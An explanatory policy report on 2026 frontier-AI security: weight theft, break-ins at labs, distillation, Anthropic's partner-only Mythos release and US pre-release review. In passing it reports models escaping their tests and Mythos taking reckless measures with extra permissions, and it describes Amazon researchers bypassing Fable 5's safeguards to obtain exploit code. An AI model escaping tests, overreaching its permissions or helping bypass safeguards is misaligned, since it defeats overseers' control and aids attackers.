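Companies have tightened security during 2026, mostly in response to what models can now do. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) identifies models' hacking ability as the main reason for changes throughout the report, including the appendix on weight security. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI said it was restricting internet access in its research systems and adding controls on access to weights. These are the companies' own descriptions, and an outsider can't tell from them whether the measures would stop a determined thief.

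### Staff warnings and break-ins

The public knows of very few thefts of frontier weights. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Thefts may be more common than this record suggests. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state operations they knew of had never become public, and copying a file leaves the original in place, which makes theft harder to notice. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for legislation, would define the unauthorised removal of weights as a critical safety incident. A duty to report such incidents would make the public record more informative, at least about the thefts that companies detect.

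Former OpenAI employees say the company often put speed before security. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a November 2026 report carried by The Indian Express, that staff had warned leaders and the board since before ChatGPT launched in 2022. Most of OpenAI's code sat in one repository, and anyone with access could read about sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. Three people also said that researchers often modified the sandboxes where they tested models, and that OpenAI did not always check the changes for security problems. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that competing AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

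OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in defences against insiders, criminals and states, and now regularly reviews its internal tools. It said its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and the shared repository doesn't contain the weights. If so, the complaints are mainly about research secrets. A rival could still use those secrets to build a similar model, but would have to pay for the training.

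Launch dates can make security worse. A New York Times article, republished by The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), reported that two employees emailed security warnings to executives months before OpenAI's models escaped their tests. Executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible for the models to come out on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. In this case, the deadline gave executives a reason to put the warnings aside.

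Outside researchers broke into both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. In July, three people from the security firm Hacktron AI got into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and from there into internal systems, including the shared code repository. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) reports that the three needed less than 72 hours and less than $3,000 worth of AI use. OpenAI paid them a $6,500 reward.

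Cathedral, a security start-up only months old, reported in early October that it had entered Anthropic's systems. According to Cathedral's account in Inc. Russia, its researchers spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. They then used AI agents to attack the commercial software that Anthropic uses for sales and administration, and within 12 hours the agents had found a way to reach meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages about advanced models. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports Anthropic's response that the intruders reached only a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems and never the source code or weights. Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

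Both companies have an interest in how the public sees the incident. Cathedral sells cybersecurity, so an alarming report helps it find customers. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of not disclosing everything it did, which would break the rules of Anthropic's reward programme. Cathedral says it minimized its access to data. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and considered them serious. He said Anthropic could have done much better with its outside software suppliers.

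No public account describes either team of intruders making a serious attempt to reach model weights, so the defences around the weights may not have been tested. Infobae therefore goes too far when it concludes that those defences stopped the intruders. It also concludes that AI laboratories guard their models closely but run their offices on the same software as other companies, and that the intruders all got in through the office systems. Data from those systems could still help someone steal weights. Salaries, job offers and private messages would help a thief choose whom to bribe or impersonate, and RAND counts a break-in as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even when several further steps remain.

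If an intruder reached the weights and defenders took a full day to cut off access, a limit of 1 megabyte per second on outbound data would let out about 4 per cent of a 2-terabyte file. At 1 gigabit per second, the intruder could copy the whole file five times in that day.

OpenAI has since decided to use the same methods on itself, announcing on 2 November that Cathedral's researchers would help attack its systems in a new "security sprint", according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* quotes OpenAI's promise to more than quadruple its rewards for critical findings and to pay up to $172,000 for exceptional ones. In August the company had also moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters'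 sources. These measures would not necessarily have stopped the OpenAI engineer charged in October with hiding a recorder in a conference room.

### Distillation

In distillation, a rival sends the model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, without taking the weights. RAND includes this among the 38 attack routes it lists, alongside model extraction, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct the weights from the model's outputs.

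Distillation begins only when a rival can query the model, so it is the one form of copying that a launch decision directly affects. A model used only inside the company is safe from distillation unless an insider passes on its answers. Each wider stage of release gives a distiller more opportunity. The copy is usually worth less than stolen weights, because the rival has to supply a capable model of its own and pay to train it, and the result may match the original only in the areas the rival's queries covered.

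RAND's SL3 includes limiting how many questions one account may ask, but rivals can get around such a limit by opening more accounts. *AI Governance Watch*, a news digest, reports that investigations have attributed more than 24,000 fake accounts to efforts by three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, to copy Anthropic's Claude. If the limit were 100 questions a day per account, 24,000 accounts could collect 2.4 million answers daily.

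This figure needs some caution because it comes from a secondary source and counts accounts, which is weak evidence of how much ability anyone copied. A developer can see the questions it receives but not what a customer trains on the answers, so an investigator would need evidence from the rival's model or its training data to show that distillation worked.

Distillation depends on the content of a model's answers as well as their number. A model's reasoning trace, the working it writes out before it answers, shows a student model how to reach a result. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reports that researchers at Xint found a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue it. The flaw let them move reasoning traces from one model to another, and Xint says this could make distillation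 cheaper. Limiting the number of questions would give little protection against such a flaw, because the distiller would learn more from each answer.

A company can make distillation harder by giving access only to customers whose identity it has checked. Thousands of fake accounts would be easy to spot among a few dozen approved organisations, and the company could compare each organisation's queries with the work that organisation had agreed to do.

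## Claude Mythos Preview: a release limited to chosen partners

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to offer to the public, and gave it only to organisations it had chosen. It is the best-documented case of partner access as a release control. Software makers gained time to fix their products, but a group of outsiders was using the model on the day of the announcement.

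### Six weeks of internal use

Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write that the model was available internally for at least six weeks before it was announced, and they want developers to report on the risks of such periods. Anthropic later said that its staff had used the model broadly, often giving it more permissions and less supervision than earlier models. In rare cases, the model took reckless measures to finish a difficult task.

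Anthropic spent part of this time looking for zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's developers don't know about. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the operating system OpenBSD by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to go from ordinary user access to complete control of a machine.

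As thezvi points out in *Claude Mythos*, Anthropic could have exploited these flaws itself before reporting them. There is no evidence that it did, but restricting outside access would not have prevented Anthropic from doing so.

### Project Glasswing and the reasons for withholding the model

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected organisations access to the model for defensive work on their own and open-source software. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Fortune (2026) reported that partners would share what they learned with the wider industry. Anthropic offered to cover up to $100 million of the participants' use of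 the model and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so the partner stage began before the public knew the model existed.

Anthropic kept the model from the public mainly because it could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. With general access, attackers could have used it to find the same flaws as the partners. thezvi contrasts this with GPT-2, which OpenAI held back out of general caution rather than because of a specific ability.

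Anthropic meant the restriction to be temporary. It wanted to develop safeguards that would block the most dangerous requests, and to try them first on a less capable model. In May it said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough yet for a public release. It also expected other developers to build equally capable models soon, which would leave defenders limited time to prepare.

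### What the partners found

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, produced the best-known result. Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found, more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. The model's advantage was finding so many so quickly. It also made fewer false reports than maintainers were used to. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* says that only months earlier, open-source projects knew AI-written bug reports mostly as "unwanted slop".

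Anthropic reported on 22 May that, after a month, the partners had together found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of which were high or critical. Outsiders couldn't check most of these figures because the partners were keeping the details secret until they had fixed the flaws.

Public records of vulnerabilities allow a more independent test. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners, Anthropic itself and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms bar from its models. For each firm and month from October 2025 to September 2026, he estimated

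log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access + error

where N is the number of vulnerabilities disclosed in the firm's products, and access is 1 for a Glasswing firm once it has the model and 0 otherwise. The firm effect removes lasting differences between firms, and the month effect removes changes that affect all of them. The estimate of β is 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, disclosures at Glasswing firms rose by about 120 per cent relative to the Chinese firms, or 36 more per firm each month. High-impact vulnerabilities rose by even more, so the increase did not come from trivial bugs.

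The estimated increase is smaller, about 40 per cent (β = 0.339), when the comparison group is 26 large firms outside China. That comparison stops in May because some of those firms may have gained access in June, so it misses the months when Glasswing disclosures rose most. The result still suggests that part of the 120 per cent reflects differences between Chinese firms and the rest of the industry.

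### Whether the fixes kept pace

Large software companies seem to have coped, at least with the flaws they disclosed. Mosk used records from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to software makers and notes when a fix appears. Glasswing firms took no longer than before to fix these flaws, and his estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 per cent. Linux distributors also passed on fixes for Glasswing firms' software as quickly as before, although they had no access to the model.

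A flaw that a company has found but neither fixed nor disclosed doesn't appear in this data. The estimated increase is about 470 disclosures a month across all 13 firms, while the partners reported finding more than 10,000 serious flaws in their first month. The firms and the partners are not identical groups, but the gap is large enough that Mosk thinks there may be a shortage of people to fix flaws that the disclosure data doesn't show.

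That shortage is visible in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. Anthropic itself scans open-source projects and publishes a running count of the flaws it has reported to them. Coopersmith (2026) shared the 22 May count with a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic has since updated the count.

| Date in 2026 | Flaws reported | Known to be patched | Share patched | No known patch |
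|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 6% | 1,499 |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the number without a known patch tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three patches a day. At about three patches a day, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

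The true backlog is probably smaller, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and some of the 3,225 reports sent without an independent check are false alarms. But the figures for serious flaws were not much better. By May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported, and some had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

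Attackers could also learn from the extra disclosures, since a published flaw is dangerous to anyone who hasn't installed the fix. Mosk finds no sign that they did. The share of Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, from a starting rate of 1.4 per cent. Part of that fall comes from the rise in disclosures. If attackers exploited 14 of 1,000 disclosed flaws before, and still exploited 14 when the firms disclosed 2,200, the share would fall to 0.6 per cent. In the comparison with large firms outside China, the number of exploited flaws did not change, so the data are stronger evidence that early access did not help attackers than that it reduced attacks.

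### The unauthorised access of April 2026

On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview regularly since the day Anthropic announced it. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group gained access through that contractor's permissions.

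The users seem to have been more curious than malicious. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that they built simple websites and did not use the model for cyberattacks. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use several other unreleased Anthropic models.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond that environment or affected its own systems. This early statement didn't settle whether the claim about other models was true.

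The length of the access is more worrying than what the group did with it. According to Fortune, the group could still use the model when Bloomberg published its report, two weeks after the announcement. Anthropic could have ended the access at any time if it had known about it. David Lindner, a security chief quoted in the same article, was not surprised that outsiders had got in so quickly.

### Why the LLaMA leak could not be undone

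Weights given only to approved users can still spread to the public, as happened with Meta's LLaMA language models. Meta announced the models on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. On 3 March, someone posted a link to a copy on 4chan, a public message board. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people had already downloaded the files and kept sharing them. Later that month, hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops.

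Meta and Anthropic had each restricted their model to approved people, and both lost control of who used it within about a week. The important difference is that Meta's researchers had LLaMA's weights, while Glasswing partners could only send requests to a model on servers that Anthropic or its cloud providers operated. One copy of LLaMA's weights was therefore enough to cause an unauthorised release, after which Meta could not decide who ran the model. The forum group had unauthorised access to Anthropic's model, which lasts only as long as the permissions do.

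Unauthorised access can still do harm when Anthropic hosts the model. Most partners each found hundreds of serious flaws in their first month. A criminal group with the same access for two weeks might have found some too, and it would have kept that knowledge after Anthropic closed the account. Hosting also stops protecting the model if someone steals the weights from the servers.

### Restricting abilities instead of the whole model

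Anthropic widened access in stages. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it added about 150 organisations on 2 June to the roughly 50 that already had the model. It then released a successor in two forms, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it describes as configurations of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks the relevant safeguards and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of less restricted access to Anthropic's models, so a defender no longer has to belong to an organisation that Anthropic picked.

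OpenAI followed the same pattern with GPT-6 Astra, which it began to roll out on 3 September. OpenAI had concluded that Astra reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability under the company's safety policy. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported that OpenAI would reserve the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers.

This kind of launch gives everyone the model's other benefits while defenders keep an advantage in security work. However, it makes the restriction depend entirely on refusals and filters. The public could not use Mythos Preview, so an outsider needed somebody's permissions to reach it. With Fable 5 or Astra, anyone with an account can send requests to a model that has the restricted abilities, so an attacker who gets past the safeguards can use them without a contractor's permissions.

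### How much a head start is worth

Early access helps because defenders have more to do than attackers. An attacker has to find a flaw and write a program that exploits it. A software maker has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a fix, and then wait for users to install it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this as a race in which the AI developer first decides who gets a new model and when. Each side then attempts one step per round, and a better model raises the chance that the step succeeds.

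A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the order of access matters. Suppose each step of finding, writing or testing succeeds with probability 0.2 per round with the old model and 0.5 with the new one. A step then takes an average of five rounds with the old model and two with the new. Shipping a fix and launching an attack each take one more round.

| Who has the new model | Defender ships a fix after | Attacker strikes after |
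|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 16 rounds | 11 rounds |
| Both sides | 7 rounds | 5 rounds |
| Defender only | 7 rounds | 11 rounds |

The attacker wins on average when both sides have the same AI model, old or new, and the defender wins only with exclusive access that lasts long enough to finish the fix. Landolt and colleagues find the same in their full model, where early access for defenders does better than either releasing the AI model to the public immediately or withholding it from everyone. Their estimates of how much AI helps with each step come from a panel of language models, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

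The result also depends on how defenders use the time that early access gives them. Mozilla shipped its fixes, so early access worked as predicted. An open-source project that has no time to read a vulnerability report gains almost nothing, and its code will still be vulnerable when attackers get a comparable model.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that the best Chinese models performed as well on cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, equally capable Chinese models would appear between August and November 2026. They may take longer, because Mosk reports that the strongest Chinese model scored 21.4 on a test of writing working exploits, while Mythos Preview scored 57.2. Even so, a head start of months is short compared with the time needed to clear the open-source backlog.

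### Unequal protection and more ways in

Partner-only access protects some people's software before others'. Anthropic's terms exclude firms controlled from China and Russia, including Huawei, Lenovo and Kaspersky. People in many countries use these firms' products, and a family with a Chinese-made router didn't choose to be excluded. Mosk concludes that the restriction has created a gap in software security between firms in different countries.

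Some of the benefit reached firms without the model. Many companies pay independent researchers for each flaw they report. After the launch, researchers who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other firms' software. They had evidently moved to code where they faced less competition from Mythos Preview. This helps the excluded firms, but the researchers had only weaker public models to use.

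Adding partners reduces the inequality but increases the risk of unauthorised access. If each organisation had a 1 per cent chance per year of letting an outsider in, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in a year would be 11 per cent with 12 organisations, 39 per cent with 50, and 87 per cent with 200, about the number after the June expansion. Contractors add to the risk, as the April incident showed, and so does every employee who can use the model. Anthropic set security conditions for the organisations it added in June, which should lower the risk from each one. To keep the overall risk at the level of 12 partners, however, each of the 200 would need to be about 17 times less likely to let an outsider in.

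Each new partner adds a similar risk, but the protection gained varies. A fix in Windows, Linux or a major browser protects huge numbers of people outside Glasswing, while a bank that scans its internal systems mainly protects itself and its customers. The case for partner access is therefore strongest for a small group that maintains widely used software and can ship fixes quickly. Open-source maintainers belong in that group because so much other software relies on their code, but most of them need help writing and testing fixes more than they need another model to find flaws.

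## Government review before public launch: Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Anthropic decided for itself who could use Mythos Preview. By the end of June 2026, the US government had forced Anthropic's next model, Fable 5, off the market three days after its launch and had persuaded OpenAI to delay the public launch of GPT-5.6.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
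| 9 June | Anthropic opens Fable 5 to the public and gives Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic disables them for everyone |
| 26 June | Some US organisations regain Mythos 5, and OpenAI starts a limited preview of GPT-5.6 |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts its controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
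| 9 July | OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to the public |
| 3 August | A White House official confirms that the review framework is final |

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), takes up three pages. About half of it is about defending government and other important computer systems, and Section 3 deals with new AI models.

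It gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models are covered after consulting other officials. Because the definition is based only on hacking ability, it would exclude a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking.

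The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The framework lets a developer ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. The developer can also give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30 days therefore come before a partner stage like Project Glasswing, and the public launch follows that stage. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a law firm's guide, warns that the public launch can therefore be delayed by more than 30 days. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft allowed the government up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14.

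The order doesn't empower anyone to block a release. It says nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created one anyway without support from a statute, and that the courts would have stopped him. However, section 5 preserves the powers that other laws give to government departments. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners.

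### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans.

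The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could write the exploit code, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5.

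A government official gave a different account, attributing the directive to Anthropic's refusal to fix vulnerabilities in the models, according to a report by The Information relayed by Digital Today. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had rejected requests to fix the vulnerabilities or halt the model. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass.

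Anthropic's account is more detailed, but Anthropic ran the tests that support it and had a product to defend. The government has not published its reasons. Both sides may have been describing the same conversation, in which officials asked for a fix and Anthropic thought nothing serious needed fixing.

The decision was difficult partly because nobody had agreed how serious a bypass must be before a government should act. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily someone could discover it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure if other models could do the same work. A technique that unlocked most of the model's hacking abilities would score high on the first two. Anthropic said that no tester had found such a technique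 for Fable 5, but that someone would eventually find one for some model.

On 26 June, the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, which DW describes as a small group of cybersecurity firms. On 30 June, the government lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day after 19 days offline. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

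In a letter lifting the restrictions, which Reuters saw, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited Anthropic's agreement to look for and address security risks. Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to provide staff to help test them. The order had made such access voluntary, and Anthropic made its most detailed public commitment to it on the day the controls ended.

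### GPT-5.6

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small set of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

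OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo on 25 June that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview, according to The Information. He hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that, as OpenAI's executives understood the procedure, the company sent the government a list of customers and got feedback on it. The executives said they couldn't share details of how the White House made its decisions.

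The preview began on 26 June. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, developers, defenders and foreign partners. But it accepted the process as the quickest route to a wide release. OpenAI also said that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, had not reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety policy.

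During the preview, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the Commerce Department, ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The public launch came on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

### Whether the government approves releases

Two days before the launch, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official pointed to the order's ban on mandatory licensing and said all testing and meetings were voluntary.

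This is correct about the order's text but harder to reconcile with how the people involved behaved. In his memo, Altman wrote of the government approving customers, and a source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" the model. OpenAI was more careful in its public announcement, saying only that it had told the government about the partners' participation.

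OpenAI also knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, argues that this made the request an implicit threat. The think tank leans left, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also calls the result a de facto preapproval regime.

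A company's refusal would be the best test of whether the process is voluntary. If the official quoted by Digital Today is right, Anthropic refused a request and promptly lost the use of its model. If Anthropic is right that officials had given it no evidence of a serious problem, the episode is weaker evidence about refusals, but it still shows that the government can force a model off the market without using the order. Either way, companies have good reason to accept a nominally voluntary 30-day review.

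### The unpublished framework

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives 1 August as the deadline for defining a covered model. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the administration had finalized its AI framework and would discuss it with companies the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

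By September, groups from the left and right were jointly asking for the review framework to be published, but it was still unpublished on 13 October. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the large companies had been able to read the rules, while the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, asks which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. The second question matters to bodies like the UK AI Security Institute, which helped test Fable 5 before its launch.

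The administration then put more emphasis on companies policing themselves. In September, it signed a voluntary accord with six companies on internal controls and outside audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes this as a move in the opposite direction from the June order. On 4 October, Trump announced a new Super Intelligence Force. It has 120 days to report on subjects including standards for advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, or until 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement.

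The latest step came on 3 December, when officials and the six companies set dates for the accord's controls and audits, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The dates are for the companies' own arrangements, so they don't settle how a government review would work or how long it could last.

### The case for review and the objections to it

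Governments have reviewed other technologies with both civilian and military uses for decades. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, criticizes the administration but accepts for this reason that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable in principle. A government can also know things a developer doesn't, such as which systems foreign hackers are targeting. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release* (2026) reports that officials wanted to give intelligence agencies time to find threats before hostile users got the model.

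Another reason is that the developer profits from the launch and the reviewer doesn't. Even Anthropic, in its protest against the directive, said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a transparent and fair process set out in law. So the disagreement is mostly about how the review should be done.

Critics object most to the secrecy. A developer can't tell in advance whether its model is covered, and outsiders can't judge whether the reviewers are competent. De Mooy adds that, days after the signing, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. Defenders could reply that a public test would show attackers which abilities the government fears and let developers train their models to pass it.

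This justifies hiding the test questions but not the procedure. De Mooy points out that US export rules have long included public thresholds, such as key length for encryption products, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. A public screen could work the same way here. It would be cruder, because hacking ability is much harder to measure than key length, and a threshold based on training compute misses improvements that developers make after the main training run with little additional compute.

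The reviewers also have wide discretion. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the result a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. The order sets a period of "up to 30 days" but doesn't specify who can extend it or what happens when it ends. De Mooy wants a fixed maximum, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. She also wants written reasons and an appeal to another authority.

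The NSA's role makes the problem of discretion worse. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that letting the NSA's director both set the standard and judge models against it leaves no outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes that officials keep the final decision but federally funded research centres do the assessments, because their contracts keep them independent of AI developers. This would take extra time, which is difficult in a 30-day window, but the centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff.

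Discretion also allows favouritism. Nobody has published criteria for choosing trusted partners, although De Mooy put the number of approved organisations at roughly 100 in August. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving its own party early access before an election and denying it to the other, or delaying one company's model while a competitor launches. These cases are hypothetical, but the think tank also notes that the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February and was trying to designate it a supply chain risk.

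The government restricted an OpenAI model two weeks after the directive, which is evidence that the directive was not purely a reprisal. But the government treated OpenAI more gently. OpenAI received a request before launch and kept its partners, whereas Anthropic received a legal order after launch and lost all its customers for the models it covered. According to Digital Today, the White House had no plan to extend the export controls to other companies. A published standard would let outsiders check whether the difference in treatment reflected a difference in risk.

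These restrictions heavily burden foreign users. The directive named them, and the first users of GPT-5.6 were US companies, although OpenAI planned to add some international partners the following week. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models abroad. A 13-day delay alone probably loses few sales. The 19-day shutdown may have done more lasting damage, because foreign hospitals and banks now know that a US government department can switch off their supplier without warning. De Mooy makes this point about every organisation that relies on such models, including American ones.

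### How well review prevents premature mass deployment

Even an informal review can delay a mass deployment, as it did with GPT-5.6. CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI had time to see how its safeguards worked with real customers before the public launch. Outsiders cannot tell whether the 13-day delay made the launch safer. OpenAI had already spent several weeks attacking its own safeguards, and neither the company nor the government has said that CAISI found a flaw that needed fixing.

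The Fable 5 case is less encouraging. Anthropic says it worked with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers for thousands of hours in total before the launch. The Amazon report still reached the government within three days of the launch. Either the testing missed a serious bypass, or the government withdrew a model used by the public without a good reason. A 30-day review would make reviewers more likely to find such a problem in time, but the public will always outnumber them and try more prompts.

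Review before release matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. Unfortunately, open-source developers were largely absent from the preview of the framework. The order also has models go first to the government, then to partners and then to the public, which suits these developers badly if they normally publish the weights in one step.

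A voluntary review also depends on the developer taking part. Large US companies have reason to do so, because they have contracts and reputations to protect and they remember what happened with Fable 5. A foreign developer has much less reason to submit a model to the NSA, and a small American developer may not know that its model is covered.

### What continues during a hold

A hold on release stops very little inside the company. The order doesn't call for a pause in training or limits on internal use, so OpenAI could keep training GPT-5.6's successors throughout the preview, and its staff could keep using the model. The weights also remain as exposed to theft as before.

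The export-control directive reached further inside the company than the order does, because it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the two models. But because it selected people by nationality, it didn't cover an American employee who wanted to misuse the models, while it did bar a foreign employee working on their safeguards.

The government also gains a powerful hacking tool. The order requires "appropriate" conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and use, but leaves their content to the unpublished framework. The NSA protects important government networks and breaks into foreign ones. During the 30 days, it could use a covered model to find flaws in widely used software, then report them to the makers or keep some secret for its own operations.

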